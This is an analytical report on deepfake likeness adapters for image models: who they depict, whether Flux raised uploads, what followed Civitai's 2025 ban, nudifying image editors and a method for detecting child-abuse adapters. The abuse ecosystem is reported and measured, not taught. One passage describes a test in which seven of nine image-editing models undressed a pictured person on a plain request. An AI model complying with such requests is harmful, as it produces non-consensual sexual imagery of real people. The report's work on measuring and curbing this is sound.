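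The tag search found 34,439 models, 80% of them LoRA adapters, with a total of 14,908,183 downloads. The 100 most popular models had 1.43 million downloads, just under 10% of the total, and the rest averaged about 390 each. On Hugging Face as a whole, by contrast, 1.5% of models account for nearly all downloads. Demand evidently extended to likenesses of thousands of different people, and removing only the most popular models would have left most of that demand unaffected.

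Of those 100 models, 97 depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups. Most of the people worked in film, television or music, while 14 models depicted adult performers and 13 depicted internet personalities. Elsewhere in the collection, some of the people labelled as celebrities were not very famous. Uploaders had also given 1,165 models an Instagram tag, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

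The 2,804 uploaders averaged 12 models each, but half had shared only one, and one user had made 975. Together the models had earned about $1,500 worth of Buzz, Civitai's virtual currency, or roughly 4 cents per model, so tips can't have motivated many of the uploaders.

### Labelling 15,349 variants by hand

Hawkins and colleagues studied what share of image-model variants depict real people and which base models they use. They searched Civitai and Hugging Face for image models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in the name. They excluded the developers' own releases, quantized copies, and variants with fewer than 250 lifetime downloads on Civitai or 10 monthly downloads on Hugging Face. On Civitai they kept only LoRA adapters. They judged from names and descriptions whether the remaining 15,349 variants were each meant to depict an identifiable person. An adapter for a film character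 counted if its example images looked like photographs of the actor.

| Base model and hub | Variants labelled | Deepfake variants | Share of variants | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, Hugging Face | 3,872 | 11 | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| Stable Diffusion, Civitai | 7,119 | 799 | 11% | 8.5% |
| Flux, Hugging Face | 1,286 | 186 | 14% | 3.3% |
| Flux, Civitai | 3,072 | 1,085 | 35% | 21% |

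Women were the subjects of 96% of the deepfake variants. In every row, these variants make up a smaller share of downloads than of uploads, so their share of uploads overstates how much they are used. On Civitai, Flux deepfake adapters averaged about 670 downloads, half the average for other Flux adapters.

The hubs' rules probably explain part of the difference between them. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents. Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people on its site, but allowed adapters that could make them if the example images were innocuous. It has since banned such adapters.

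Hawkins and colleagues also labelled 257 of the deepfake variants, or 12%, as sexual. They applied this label to every variant that depicts an adult performer, so the figure mostly reflects the profession of the person depicted and is weak evidence of what users generate.

### The cost of making a likeness

The figures of 20 images and 15 minutes for training a likeness adapter come from model descriptions and online tutorials, because Hawkins and colleagues trained none themselves. The 15-minute figure is from a YouTube video advertising the method, and some of the most popular models were reportedly trained on around 200 images. The figures are best read as minimums, and an adapter trained with so little may not produce a good likeness.

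Even the high end is cheap, and people no longer need a suitable graphics card of their own. Civitai's *Flux 1 LoRA training* page prices a default run on the company's servers at 2,000 Buzz, or about $2 at the exchange rate that Hawkins and colleagues give. For comparison, Nvidia's mathematics fine-tune needed 14 million problems and solutions. Adding a face is one of the cheapest additions anyone can make to a model, and the photographs may be harder to get than the computing power.

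### A second study of Civitai

Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, analyzed Civitai as a whole over the same period. They collected data on 40,630,560 images and 231,252 models, 221,304 of which were adapters. To find likenesses, they used a "person of interest" flag in Civitai's records instead of the "Celebrity" tag, and found 33,804 flagged adapters, or 15.3% of the adapters. This is close to the total from the tag search, although neither study establishes how much the two lists overlap. *What Lurks Within?* (2025), a study of methods for auditing shared image models, also lists "celebrity" among the most frequent tags on Civitai.

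To find out whom the adapters depict, Wagner and Cetinic extracted names from the adapters' titles and asked three language models for each person's full name, country, gender and professions. They kept a person only if at least two models gave the same name and country and all three gave the same gender. This left 8,243 people. Actors were the largest group among both women and men, followed by adult performers among women and public figures among men. The language models could recognize only people with a public record, so the method leaves out private people, for whom an adapter adds the most capability.

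In their image data, Civitai rated 41% of the images posted in January 2023 and 80% of those posted in December 2024 above its mildest level. The mildest level is suitable for all ages, and the higher levels run from mildly suggestive to pornographic. The trend is evidence of growing demand for sexual images in general, but it does not show how people used likeness adapters, because Civitai did not allow explicit images of real people on the site.

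In a small test, Wagner and Cetinic gave the ten most downloaded full models the single-word prompts "woman" and "man". The women were mostly nude, while many of the men wore professional clothes. Because an adapter has to run on a full model, a likeness adapter trained on ordinary portraits may produce sexual images when someone loads it into a popular model, even without a sexual prompt.

### Whether Flux caused the rise in uploads

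The number of new "Celebrity" models on Civitai jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux. It reached almost 2,400 in December, compared with an average of about 1,300 a month since the first one appeared in November 2022. Deepfakes rose to 44.3% of the labelled Flux adapters on Civitai in December. The share for the whole period is 35%, so the higher figure must cover only adapters uploaded that month. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that Flux's release made deepfake generators more accessible to the public.

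A before-and-after comparison misleads if something else changed at the same time, and Civitai was growing fast. The number of likeness models uploaded in a month is

D = N × s

where N is the number of all models uploaded and s is the share that depict real people. If the platform was merely growing, N would rise and s would stay the same. Hawkins and colleagues plot D for each month but not N, so their chart cannot separate growth from a change in what people made.

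Wagner and Cetinic's image counts give a rough measure of growth. The number of images users posted per month rose by 18.5% in July 2024 and 12.5% in August. If model uploads grew at a similar pace, that growth alone would not explain a sudden jump in August. It may explain much of the later increase, since monthly images rose by another 40% between August and December.

In August, Civitai (2024) also launched a tool for training Flux adapters on its site and held a contest to celebrate. Contest entries had to be suitable for work, but both the tool and the contest gave people reasons to train Flux adapters that were unrelated to how well Flux draws faces. The size of the jump is therefore a poor measure of how much better Flux itself is at likenesses. A developer weighing a release should still count such effects among its consequences, because neither the tool nor the contest would have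 existed without Flux.

Some of the new uploads probably replaced older ones. A user with 100 Stable Diffusion adapters of actresses can retrain them on Flux, which adds 100 to D and may improve the pictures but affects nobody new. Wagner and Cetinic found about four likeness adapters for every person they could identify. The true ratio is lower, because their filters removed many people, but multiple adapters of the same person are clearly common.

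The contrast between 11% of Stable Diffusion adapters and 35% of Flux adapters depends on a search of model names. Many uploaders name a likeness adapter after the person and leave out the base model. They had little need to mention Stable Diffusion in 2023, but in late 2024 they had good reason to mention Flux. The search may therefore have missed a larger share of the Stable Diffusion likenesses and exaggerated the contrast. The deepfake adapters it found on Civitai had 1.48 million downloads, only a tenth of the total for "Celebrity" models, so it did miss a great deal. Still, Flux probably did attract a disproportionate number of likenesses, since 35% is more than twice the 15.3% that Wagner and Cetinic found across all base models without searching names.

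The 44.3% figure for December is less reliable. Hawkins and colleagues submitted their paper on 22 January 2025, so an adapter uploaded in December had only a few weeks to reach the 250 downloads needed for inclusion. If likenesses of famous people reach that number sooner than other adapters, the filter inflated their share. The sample also has only about 600 Flux adapters per month, so a single user who added 60 likenesses in December would have raised that month's share by about 6 percentage points.

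Hawkins and colleagues suggest that Flux might have had this effect because it produces better images and is cheaper to customize. The second reason is doubtful, since Flux is now the most expensive image model to train with that tool on Civitai. Quality is more plausible, and it would have attracted makers of other adapters too. In December 2024, *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024) still ranked Stable Diffusion 1.5 first on Civitai, with 31% of LoRA adapters, and SDXL, a larger model in the same family, second, with 25%. By July 2026, according to *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), Flux was the base for 68.7% of 63,288 image adapters on a large hosting platform. The paper doesn't name the platform, so this figure and the Civitai ones may not form a single trend.

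Platform growth is therefore a poor explanation for the August jump. Flux, together with the tools and publicity around it, probably caused part of the jump, but how much is unknown. Wagner and Cetinic's dataset includes dates, base models and the real-person flag, so researchers could compare Flux and Stable Diffusion adapters uploaded in the same months. The case that Flux added to the total would be much stronger if likenesses became more common only among Flux adapters and uploads of Stable Diffusion likenesses did not fall enough to offset the increase.

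### What metadata leave out

Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they could not check whether any adapter produces a recognizable face. Some surely fail, which means the number of uploads overstates the number of working adapters. Many of the example images were almost indistinguishable from photographs, but uploaders naturally show their best results.

Sexual use is harder to estimate. People also use likenesses for parody and fan art, so counting all 34,439 "Celebrity" models as tools for making NCII (non-consensual intimate imagery, or sexual images of a real person made or shared without consent) would overstate the number. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the models "sexy", 8.6% "pornstar" and only 0.1% "nsfw", but counting only the models with openly sexual labels would miss others, because Civitai's rules gave uploaders a reason to be discreet and users can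 combine a likeness adapter that has no sexual content with one that does. One of the 30 most downloaded adapters in Wagner and Cetinic's data, with 363,060 downloads, has a name that refers to "nudifying" people.

Some adapter files preserve their training captions, which are better evidence of content than promotional tags. About half of the popular adapters with readable captions had at least one sexual term in those captions, but Wagner and Cetinic don't report that figure separately for likeness adapters.

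Both studies leave out privately trained adapters, so their totals are too low, perhaps by a wide margin. RunPod, which rents graphics processors to Civitai, quotes a Civitai engineer as saying that users trained 868,069 LoRA adapters on RunPod's machines in one month. That is about four times as many adapters as Wagner and Cetinic found on the whole Civitai site. The number comes from a marketing page, covers every subject and presumably includes failed attempts. But if only 1% of the adapters depicted real people, that would be about 8,700 in a month, compared with the 2,400 "Celebrity" models published in December 2024. This estimate excludes adapters that people train on their own computers.

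Unpublished adapters probably depict private individuals more often than published ones do. Someone who trains an adapter on photographs of a colleague has little reason to upload it under the colleague's name. Public data therefore undercount the victims and probably understate the share who are private individuals.

The count has two smaller sources of error. Uploaders can misapply or omit the "Celebrity" tag, which could raise or lower the count. Up to 716 of the labelled variants appear on both hubs, so adding the two hubs' counts includes some variants twice.

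Neither study traces a harmful image to an adapter. Hawkins and colleagues cite a finding that 15% of US high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone associated with their school. Software that alters a photograph of a clothed person can make such an image without an adapter for that person, so attributing all these cases to likeness adapters would overstate their role.

### Downloads as a measure of uplift

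The 14.9 million downloads are the closest thing to a measure of use in these data. The count overstates use when people download files they never open, download each new version of the same adapter, or collect hundreds of adapters. It also understates use, because people can make any number of images after one download and can run adapters on Civitai's servers without downloading them. These errors don't offset each other predictably, so 14.9 million is not an estimate of how many people used the adapters or how many images they made.

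Even an exact count of users would not measure capability uplift, which depends on what each user could already do with the base model. A closer measure would be

total uplift = u₁g₁ + u₂g₂ + …

where, for each adapter, u is the number of people who use it and g is the increase in the share of images that show a recognizable likeness. Suppose that the base model succeeds 60% of the time for a film star and never for a student, and that an adapter raises both figures to 90%. The gain is 30 points for the star and 90 for the student. If 10,000 people use the star's adapter and five use the student's, the star's contributes 3,000 to the total and the student's 4.5.

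With these invented numbers, the adapter that adds less for each user accounts for most of the total, and a ranking by downloads would give it even more weight. Real downloads probably follow the same pattern, since the most popular models mostly depict film, television and music stars, whom a base model is most likely to draw well without an adapter. The total also doesn't measure harm, since five classmates with an adapter of the student may do her more damage than thousands of strangers do to the star.

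An evaluator could measure g directly with the face-matching score that Verma and colleagues used, by comparing images from a base model and an adapter on the same prompts. Using consenting volunteers as subjects would avoid the ethical objection to generating images of people without their agreement. The same test could compare a Flux adapter with a Stable Diffusion adapter of the same volunteer. The difference between those two adapters matters most for the marginal risk of Flux, because Civitai users had already been sharing likeness models for 21 months when Flux was released.

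## What happened after model hubs restricted likeness adapters

In May 2025, Civitai banned every model and image that depicted a real person. By then the site had listed more than 30,000 likeness adapters, and people had downloaded many copies. Within about a year, popular image editors could undress a person using a single photograph, without an adapter of that person. The studies published since trace where files and users went, but they don't establish whether people now make fewer fake sexual images than they would have without the ban.

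### Civitai's ban and the pressure behind it

Civitai tightened its rules in stages. In August 2024 it prohibited "bounties", paid requests to other users, for depictions of real people. The technology news site 404 Media reported that in 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai stopped creators from earning money with likeness content and made that content harder to find. Civitai then lost its card processor, and card payments were to stop on 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

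Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025), dated 22 May, announced the full ban. It covered both public figures and private individuals, even in innocent images. It also covered fan art of Indiana Jones, because Harrison Ford plays him. Civitai said it had to finish the change that week to continue talks with specialist payment companies. It also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, and said it was working with other companies on ways to verify consent, which might allow some likeness models to return.

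The American law was the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed three days earlier. Rosenfeld and Myers (2025) explain in *2025 Take It Down Act* that it targets the publication of intimate images without consent, both real and computer-generated, and requires sites that host users' content to remove them. That requirement took effect in May 2026. The Act makes people who share the images and sites that host them liable, but not people who make the tools or teach others to use them. It therefore did not require Civitai to delete an adapter trained on ordinary portraits, and the payment companies' demands better explain why the ban was so broad.

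Hugging Face's policy already prohibited sexual content made without consent and all sexual content involving minors. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mostly about how well the company enforced these rules.

### Paid requests before the ban

Civitai's bounties show what its users wanted and could not find. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 bounties posted between 15 October 2023 and 30 January 2025. (The paper gives this period as 14 months, though the dates span more than 15.) About 62% were for a LoRA adapter, so most requesters wanted a tool they could reuse.

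The researchers had a language model flag requests to depict real people, then checked each one by hand. This left 323 deepfake requests, or 6.7% of the total. Of these, 289 were to depict women and 31 to depict men. Civitai's image ratings put only 24 of the 323 in its adult categories. The true number of adult requests may be higher, because the language model refused to process very explicit images and the researchers had to search those requests by title and description alone.

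Civitai displayed a notice on some of these pages saying that only work-safe images were allowed and explaining how the person depicted could request removal. The notice appeared on 85.6% of the work-safe deepfake requests but only 58.3% of the adult ones, where it mattered most. The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Only 24 requests were for adult images, and 14 of them had the notice, so the underlying rate for adult requests could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 76%.

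Users kept requesting likenesses of real people after Civitai prohibited such requests in August 2024, and Ghosh and colleagues still found some while writing their paper. The rule may have reduced the number of requests, but the paper doesn't give a monthly count of deepfake requests before and after August 2024, which would show whether it did.

Bounties of all kinds paid an average of $5 to $6, not counting payments that users arranged privately. If likeness adapters cost about as much as other requests, someone who can no longer download one for free can have it remade for a few dollars. After the ban, finding someone willing to remake it is harder than paying for it.

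### Copies that outlived the ban

Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their files. Users had begun organizing an archive earlier in May, when they learned of the pressure from payment companies. By July they had re-uploaded more than 5,000 banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about a seventh of the likeness adapters that Wagner and Cetinic counted on Civitai at the end of 2024. The archived models may have accounted for a larger share of use if the organizers saved the most popular files first.

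Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that Hugging Face removed some of the models after the publication sent it their addresses, but left others online. Tensor.Art, another site for sharing image models, restricted celebrity and pornographic models in the same month, again because of payment processors. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* described creators as running out of easy places to host their work.

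Some models stayed available in an archive after the original hub deleted them. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied a board on 4chan, a largely anonymous forum, where people requested fake sexual images of real people. In 41 days of early 2026, the researchers found links to 1,451 models that their publishers described as sexual. Nearly all the links led to one archive, and the original hub had deleted 63% of the archived models at least once.

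The 63% figure is the share of surviving models that a hub had deleted, not the share of deleted models that survive. An archive of deleted files would have a high share even if it had saved very few of them. Here, 63% is about 900 models, compared with the tens of thousands that Civitai removed. Even a small archive can affect many people. Of the 1,451 models, 864 were adapters for a specific person, and they depicted 492 celebrities, nearly all of them women.

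### How newcomers learn to make their own

An archive can supply only the adapters that somebody has already made. To depict anyone else, a user needs to know how to train a new adapter, and forum users teach that skill. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) analyzed 282,154 comments on 4chan and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit communities, covering 9 June to 21 November 2025. They labelled 400 of the 4chan comments by hand and used software to label the rest. They analyzed only the text, not the images.

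4chan users reposted the same guides whenever they started a new thread. The guides directed readers to 156 LoRA files, which depicted 141 female celebrities and no men, and gave step-by-step instructions for training an adapter, including on rented processors. When one user asked how to make sexual images of acquaintances, another recommended the guide and claimed to have made adapters of every girl they knew. Model hubs cannot remove adapters like these because their makers do not upload them.

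Users taught others or shared resources in only 1.3% of the 4chan comments. To study the influence of these comments, Medeiros and colleagues followed the 391 users who posted under a name. Of these, 172 shared generated images, including 71 who had first appeared in another role. Before they began sharing images, 40 of those 71 (56%) had interacted with someone who taught.

This is weak evidence that the teaching led onlookers to start making images. One would also need to know how many users interacted with a teacher but never made an image. Very active users meet more people, including teachers, so contact with teachers and making images would tend to go together even if the lessons had no effect. Named users also wrote fewer than 5% of the comments and may not resemble the anonymous majority.

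People had plenty of reason to learn, since most requests for images went unanswered. Medeiros and colleagues found that only 62 of 17,702 such requests (0.4%) received a reply with an image or resource. Cui and colleagues studied a different board by matching faces in the requests to faces in the results, and found a rate of 22.6%. Much of this difference may come from the methods, and both studies probably missed some successful requests.

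On Reddit, which served people with less skill, 3,683 submissions mentioned a commercial "nudify" app, which charges a fee to make a fake nude image of the person in an uploaded photograph. Two-thirds of these submissions included a referral link that could earn the poster credits. Mentions of the most popular app fell sharply after October 2025, when its operator reserved the right to cancel such credits. Some users moved to other apps, but the drop suggests that removing a financial incentive can quickly reduce promotion.

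### Image editors that need no adapter of the person

Free tools now offer much the same service as the paid apps. Hugging Face hosts "Spaces", small programs that users publish and anyone can run in a browser. In *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined what these tools could do, what safeguards they had and what people asked them to do.

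The capability test covered the models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked as most relevant on 25 June 2026. Each model received an AI-generated picture of a person and one plain request to make the person topless, with no tricks to get around safeguards. Seven of the top nine models complied.

The result applies to nine leading tools, not to the 2.9 million models on the site. Bouchaud and Semenzin don't measure how well the tools preserve a real person's face. They also don't separate developers' official releases from fine-tunes. That distinction matters for measuring uplift because if an official release complies, the capability was there at launch and a test of the base model could have found it. When only a fine-tune complies, somebody later added the capability or removed a refusal.

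To look for safeguards, the researchers collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 tasks and had a language model read the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% of these Spaces checked the output for explicit content, and none checked the user's request or uploaded picture. Reading the code would miss any moderation by an outside service that a Space relies on, so the true share with some protection could be higher.

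The researchers then published their own image-editing Spaces, which logged requests and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 distinct requests in 33 languages. A language model classified 73% of them as sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% (about 61% of all requests) were to undress or otherwise sexualize the person in the uploaded picture. The targets were women in 95% of cases, and 6.7% of the sexual requests targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of requests involved a recognizable person.

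Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound, because they had not advertised their Spaces for sexual use. It could also be too high, because people whose requests mainstream assistants have refused have a special reason to try an unfamiliar tool, and a user who gets an error may reword the request several times. The researchers logged no identities, so they could not count users, and they did not know how many of the pictures showed real people. The experiment is strong evidence that such demand exists on Hugging Face, but the percentage is a poor estimate for the whole site.

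AI Forensics shared the findings with Hugging Face before publication and included some of the company's feedback in the report. Within days of publication, the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress published a letter to the company about the findings, and France's High Commissioner for Children referred the matter to the European Commission, the French media regulator and a police reporting service, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026). In August, AI Forensics updated its project page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), to announce a prototype that had automatically found Spaces able to make such images. If the prototype works reliably, Hugging Face could screen Spaces without waiting for complaints.

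The European Parliament approved a ban on nudification systems in June 2026. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reports the objection that the ban will miss tools hosted on Hugging Face because they are not apps. This may be too pessimistic, since Bouchaud and Semenzin describe the ban as also covering systems that lack reasonable safeguards against making nudified images.

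App stores also carry apps that can produce fake nudes. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps from Apple's and Google's stores and found that 109 could do so, according to beSpacific's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores* (2026).

### Why adapter counts can fall while the capability spreads

An image-editing model takes a person's face from one uploaded photograph, so nobody has to train an adapter, which needs 20 or more pictures.

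The images on 4chan are consistent with this change. Cui and colleagues used a commercial detector to estimate which model had made each image or video. SDXL, the most common base for the adapters that users shared, accounted for 36% of celebrity images but only 18% of images of other people, for whom ready-made adapters rarely exist. Wan, an open-weight model that can animate a single photograph, made an estimated 61% of celebrity videos and 71% of videos of other people.

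People who are not celebrities appeared in 55.8% of the fake sexual images and videos in this sample. Cui and colleagues contrast this with 4.7% in earlier work and describe a shift away from celebrities. But the choice of sites may explain much of the difference, because the earlier studies covered sites that allowed only celebrity content or mostly attracted it. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) read 1,000 opening posts from November 2024 to September 2025 on the same 4chan board. Most of the targets already seemed to be private individuals.

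Adapters are still useful, but some now add sexual content instead of a person's face. Stable Diffusion's base model could already draw nudity, so the adapter supplied the face. Wan can take the face from a photograph, and an adapter can add the sexual content that Wan's developers say they filtered out of the training data. About 40% of the sexual models linked on 4chan were general ones, made for a type of scene or a group of people. A ban on real-person likenesses does not cover these adapters because they don't depict a specific person.

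Image editors that can reproduce a person's likeness from one photograph complicate measuring capability uplift by comparing an adapter with its base model. In an invented example, a base model never draws a particular student recognizably, while an adapter succeeds 90% of the time. If a new editor succeeds 85% of the time from one photograph, the best adapter adds only 5 points over the editor, instead of 90 over the base model. The number of likeness adapters and the uplift from each would both fall, even though many more people could now make the image.

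An evaluator should therefore also record the absolute success rate. For example, they could recruit several consenting volunteers, give the best freely available tools one photograph of each, and ask for a harmless new scene. They could then measure how often the face remains recognizable and how much time, money and skill the task takes. Repeating this every few months would track the spread of the likeness capability, whether or not it came from adapters. A separate test on synthetic faces, like the one by AI Forensics, could track whether the tools refuse sexual requests.

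### Displacement and friction

Removing an adapter from a hub can reduce its use by making it harder to find, or it can send users elsewhere. Both usually happen, and the question is how much of the lost use reappears:

displacement share = G / L

L is the use that the restricted hub loses, and G is the extra use elsewhere that the restriction causes. If a hub loses 100,000 downloads a month and other sites gain 30,000 because of it, the displacement share is 30% and total use falls by 70,000. A researcher who measures only one of these changes could mistake the other sites' growth for a failed ban, or the hub's loss for a complete success.

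Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro provide the most careful estimate of growth on other sites, though they studied a different disruption. The US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025, and MrDeepfakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes, shut down a week later. The two researchers compared weekly activity in the deepfake sections of 4chan and two unnamed forums with activity in other pornographic sections of the same sites. For each deepfake section, they weighted the other sections so that their combined activity tracked that section's activity before the vote. They then estimated the effect as any later gap between the two.

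After the vote, the first forum's deepfake section had 737 more posts a week than its comparison mix, the second forum's AI section had 103 more, and the 4chan request board had 3,294 more. In each case, when the researchers repeated the calculation for other sections, none diverged as much from its own comparison. But on 4chan they had only ten sections to rank, so the request board would rank first by chance one time in ten.

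These results are good evidence that activity on the three sites did not collapse, but weaker evidence that the vote and the shutdown caused the growth. On the first forum, the rise began in mid-March, well before the vote. Better image and video generators would also have increased deepfake posts without increasing other pornography, so the comparison cannot separate their effect from displacement. MrDeepfakes had averaged only about 130 posts a week over its lifetime, so users who moved from there probably account for only part of the increase. Civitai's ban fell within the period after the vote, so its effect cannot be separated from the others.

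The evidence on Civitai's ban itself is weaker. Mentions of adapters and other resources on 4chan rose briefly in July and August 2025, which Medeiros and colleagues interpret as possible displacement. Their data begin 18 days after the announcement, so there is no baseline from before it. The data also cover only 22 days of June, so July would have 41% more mentions than June even at a constant daily rate.

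A later study has the same weakness. 4chan closed its request board in May 2026, the month the Act's duties for platforms began. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* found more than 36,000 posts about AI image-making on another board between 20 May and 8 September, with a rise in late June and a peak in early August. Some users wanted to make sexual images of real people on their own computers, but many posts were about harmless uses. News coverage of the AI Forensics report shortly before the August peak may also have attracted interest.

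There are also signs that the restrictions made such images harder to produce. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that the ban would significantly hamper their production, at least temporarily. In July 2025, a 4chan user complained that people now had to make private adapters of celebrities, and could not find any for two of the women they wanted. An archived adapter is also less convenient than one that runs on Civitai's servers, because the user has to own or rent a suitable computer and set up the software.

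Making likeness adapters harder to get affects casual users most, but they can also switch most easily to a free image editor or a nudify app. The restrictions will therefore reduce harm much less if anyone with a photograph can still use those tools. They probably do more to protect people whom image editors depict poorly or whose adapters nobody archived.

Better data could separate these effects. Researchers could estimate the survival rate, which the 63% figure does not measure, by taking a random sample of the adapters Civitai removed and using its recorded file hashes to search for identical copies elsewhere. Civitai could provide L by releasing monthly totals of downloads and on-site image generation for likeness adapters before the ban. Estimating G would require the same totals from other hosts, with adapters of fictional characters as a comparison group to show how fast adapter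 use was growing anyway.

Download counts alone would still miss people who switched to editors. To detect them, researchers would need to sample fake sexual images repeatedly from the same forums, starting before a restriction, and record the likely source model and type of target for each image. If the added difficulty mostly deters users, images of people whose adapters disappeared should become rarer relative to images of people whose adapters stayed online. If users find copies of the missing adapters, the number of images should recover, with the same source models as before. If users switch to editors, the number should also recover, but the source models should change.

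## Detecting adapters for child abuse imagery without generating images

The operator of a model hub can usually find out what an adapter does by generating images with it. But generating child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is a crime in many countries, even as a test. The hub Civitai has to rely on users and outside organizations to alert it to such models, according to *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, from MIT, Boston University and the child-protection nonprofit Thorn, developed a method that instead examines how an adapter changes a model's internal calculations. It detected all 126 abuse-specialized adapters in a field test. On a large hub, however, most of its flags would probably be false alarms.

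### What the incident figures count

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse images online and gets them removed, publishes several counts of AI-generated material. Its *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) counts images and videos together, while its *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) counts reports, which can each cover many files. A UK government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), gives the number of videos for 2025, and The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) gives the number for 2024.

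| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing AI-generated material | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| AI-generated images and videos | about 7,040 | 8,029 | +14% |
| Videos only | 13 | 3,443 | +26,385% |
| Still images only | about 7,030 | about 4,590 | −35% |

The last row is calculated by subtraction, assuming that the combined total includes every video. The same organization's data for the same year show a rise of 14%, 154% or 26,385%, or a fall of 35%, depending on the unit. The 26,385% figure is so high mainly because the 2024 count was only 13 videos. Even so, an increase of more than 3,400 videos is substantial, and nearly two-thirds of the 2025 videos were in the most serious category under UK law.

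The American figures are larger and harder to interpret. US companies must report any CSAM they find on their services to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes the reports to the police. NCMEC received 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*, 1.5 million in 2025. Of the 2025 reports, 1.1 million came from Amazon's scans of AI training data for suspected abuse images and included no information about offenders or victims that the police could act on.

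NCMEC has since changed the headline number for 2025. One version of its web page *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 1.5 million, and a later version gives "more than 400,000". In September 2025, NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call* (2025) gave 440,419 for the first six months. The categories in the later version of the web page add up to only about 397,000 for the whole year, so the half-year figure probably included some of Amazon's reports.

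About 182,000 of the 2025 reports involved offenders. In about 145,000, users applied AI to an existing abuse file without a text prompt. In 30,000, they uploaded a file and used text prompts to try to generate abuse images from it. Only about 7,000 involved users who generated or possessed AI-made CSAM. More than 200,000 other reports mentioned AI but lacked enough information to tell how anyone had used it.

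The number of reports depends on three quantities:

reports = amount of material × share detected × share of detected material reported

If the amount of material doubles while the share detected rises from 5% to 20%, reports increase eightfold. Changes in the law also affect how much of the detected material companies report. Reports of child sex trafficking to NCMEC rose by 323% in 2025, which NCMEC attributes largely to a 2024 law requiring companies to report it. From February 2027, if Parliament approves, large platforms in Britain will have to look for previously unseen abuse images in publicly shared content, according to *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026). Reports will probably go up then even if the amount of material doesn't.

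An analyst who relied on companies' labels would also undercount AI-generated files. NCMEC staff classified more than 158,000 files reported between 2023 and 2025 as AI-generated, while the companies that sent the reports had labelled only about 11,000.

None of these counts measures how many images came from fine-tuned open-weight models. They probably miss such images more often than others, because companies can detect and report what people generate on their services but not what people generate on their own computers. The best direct evidence is an anonymous web page, found by the IWF, with links to models made to depict 128 named victims of abuse. The government's factsheet also says that offenders train models on abuse images or on the likeness of a particular child, and sell them. This evidence shows that such models exist and circulate, but not how many there are or how much of the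 material they produce.

Harm to identifiable children is better documented. NCMEC knows of more than 275 victims of AI-generated CSAM identified in 2024 and 2025, and in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life. Children in the UK can use Report Remove to ask for sexual images of themselves to be taken down. In the first half of 2026, the service received 420 reports of images that children believed to be fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Not all of these images were made with AI, and those that were may have come from "nudify" apps instead of adapters.

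### The law on testing

In the United States and several other jurisdictions, attempting to generate CSAM is illegal whatever the purpose, even if the attempt fails, according to Suriyakumar and colleagues. An evaluator could therefore break the law by testing a model that turns out to be safe. The UK government announcement *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* acknowledges that criminal liability keeps developers from safety-testing their models for this material. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies* (2025), the minister responsible for the proposed change in the law explains that developers can't tell when their safeguards fail or whether a fix has worked.

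The UK Parliament has since passed a partial solution in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. The Act lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorized testers a defence to offences they would otherwise commit. This power also covers tests for extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate imagery. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records that the House of Lords was told authorization would come with rigorous conditions. The defence will not apply until the regulations are made, and the government does not appear to have made any by early December 2026. A British developer who generated such images as a test would probably still risk prosecution.

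The Act also makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", which can be a program, a file or a service. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Possessing an abuse image was already a crime in the UK, but possessing a model fine-tuned to make such images was not. A general-purpose model does not qualify just because somebody could misuse it, since the definition requires that someone made or adapted it for use in creating abuse images. According to the factsheet, the government does not intend to criminalize AI developers.

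This offence was not in force when the Act became law. The Act's commencement section lets the Secretary of State set the start dates for most provisions, and in late August 2026 the UK's official legislation website still listed this offence as not in force, though it may have started since. The equivalent offence for tools that make fake intimate images of adults has been in force since 29 June 2026 and carries a maximum sentence of three years. It covers making and supplying a tool but not merely possessing one.

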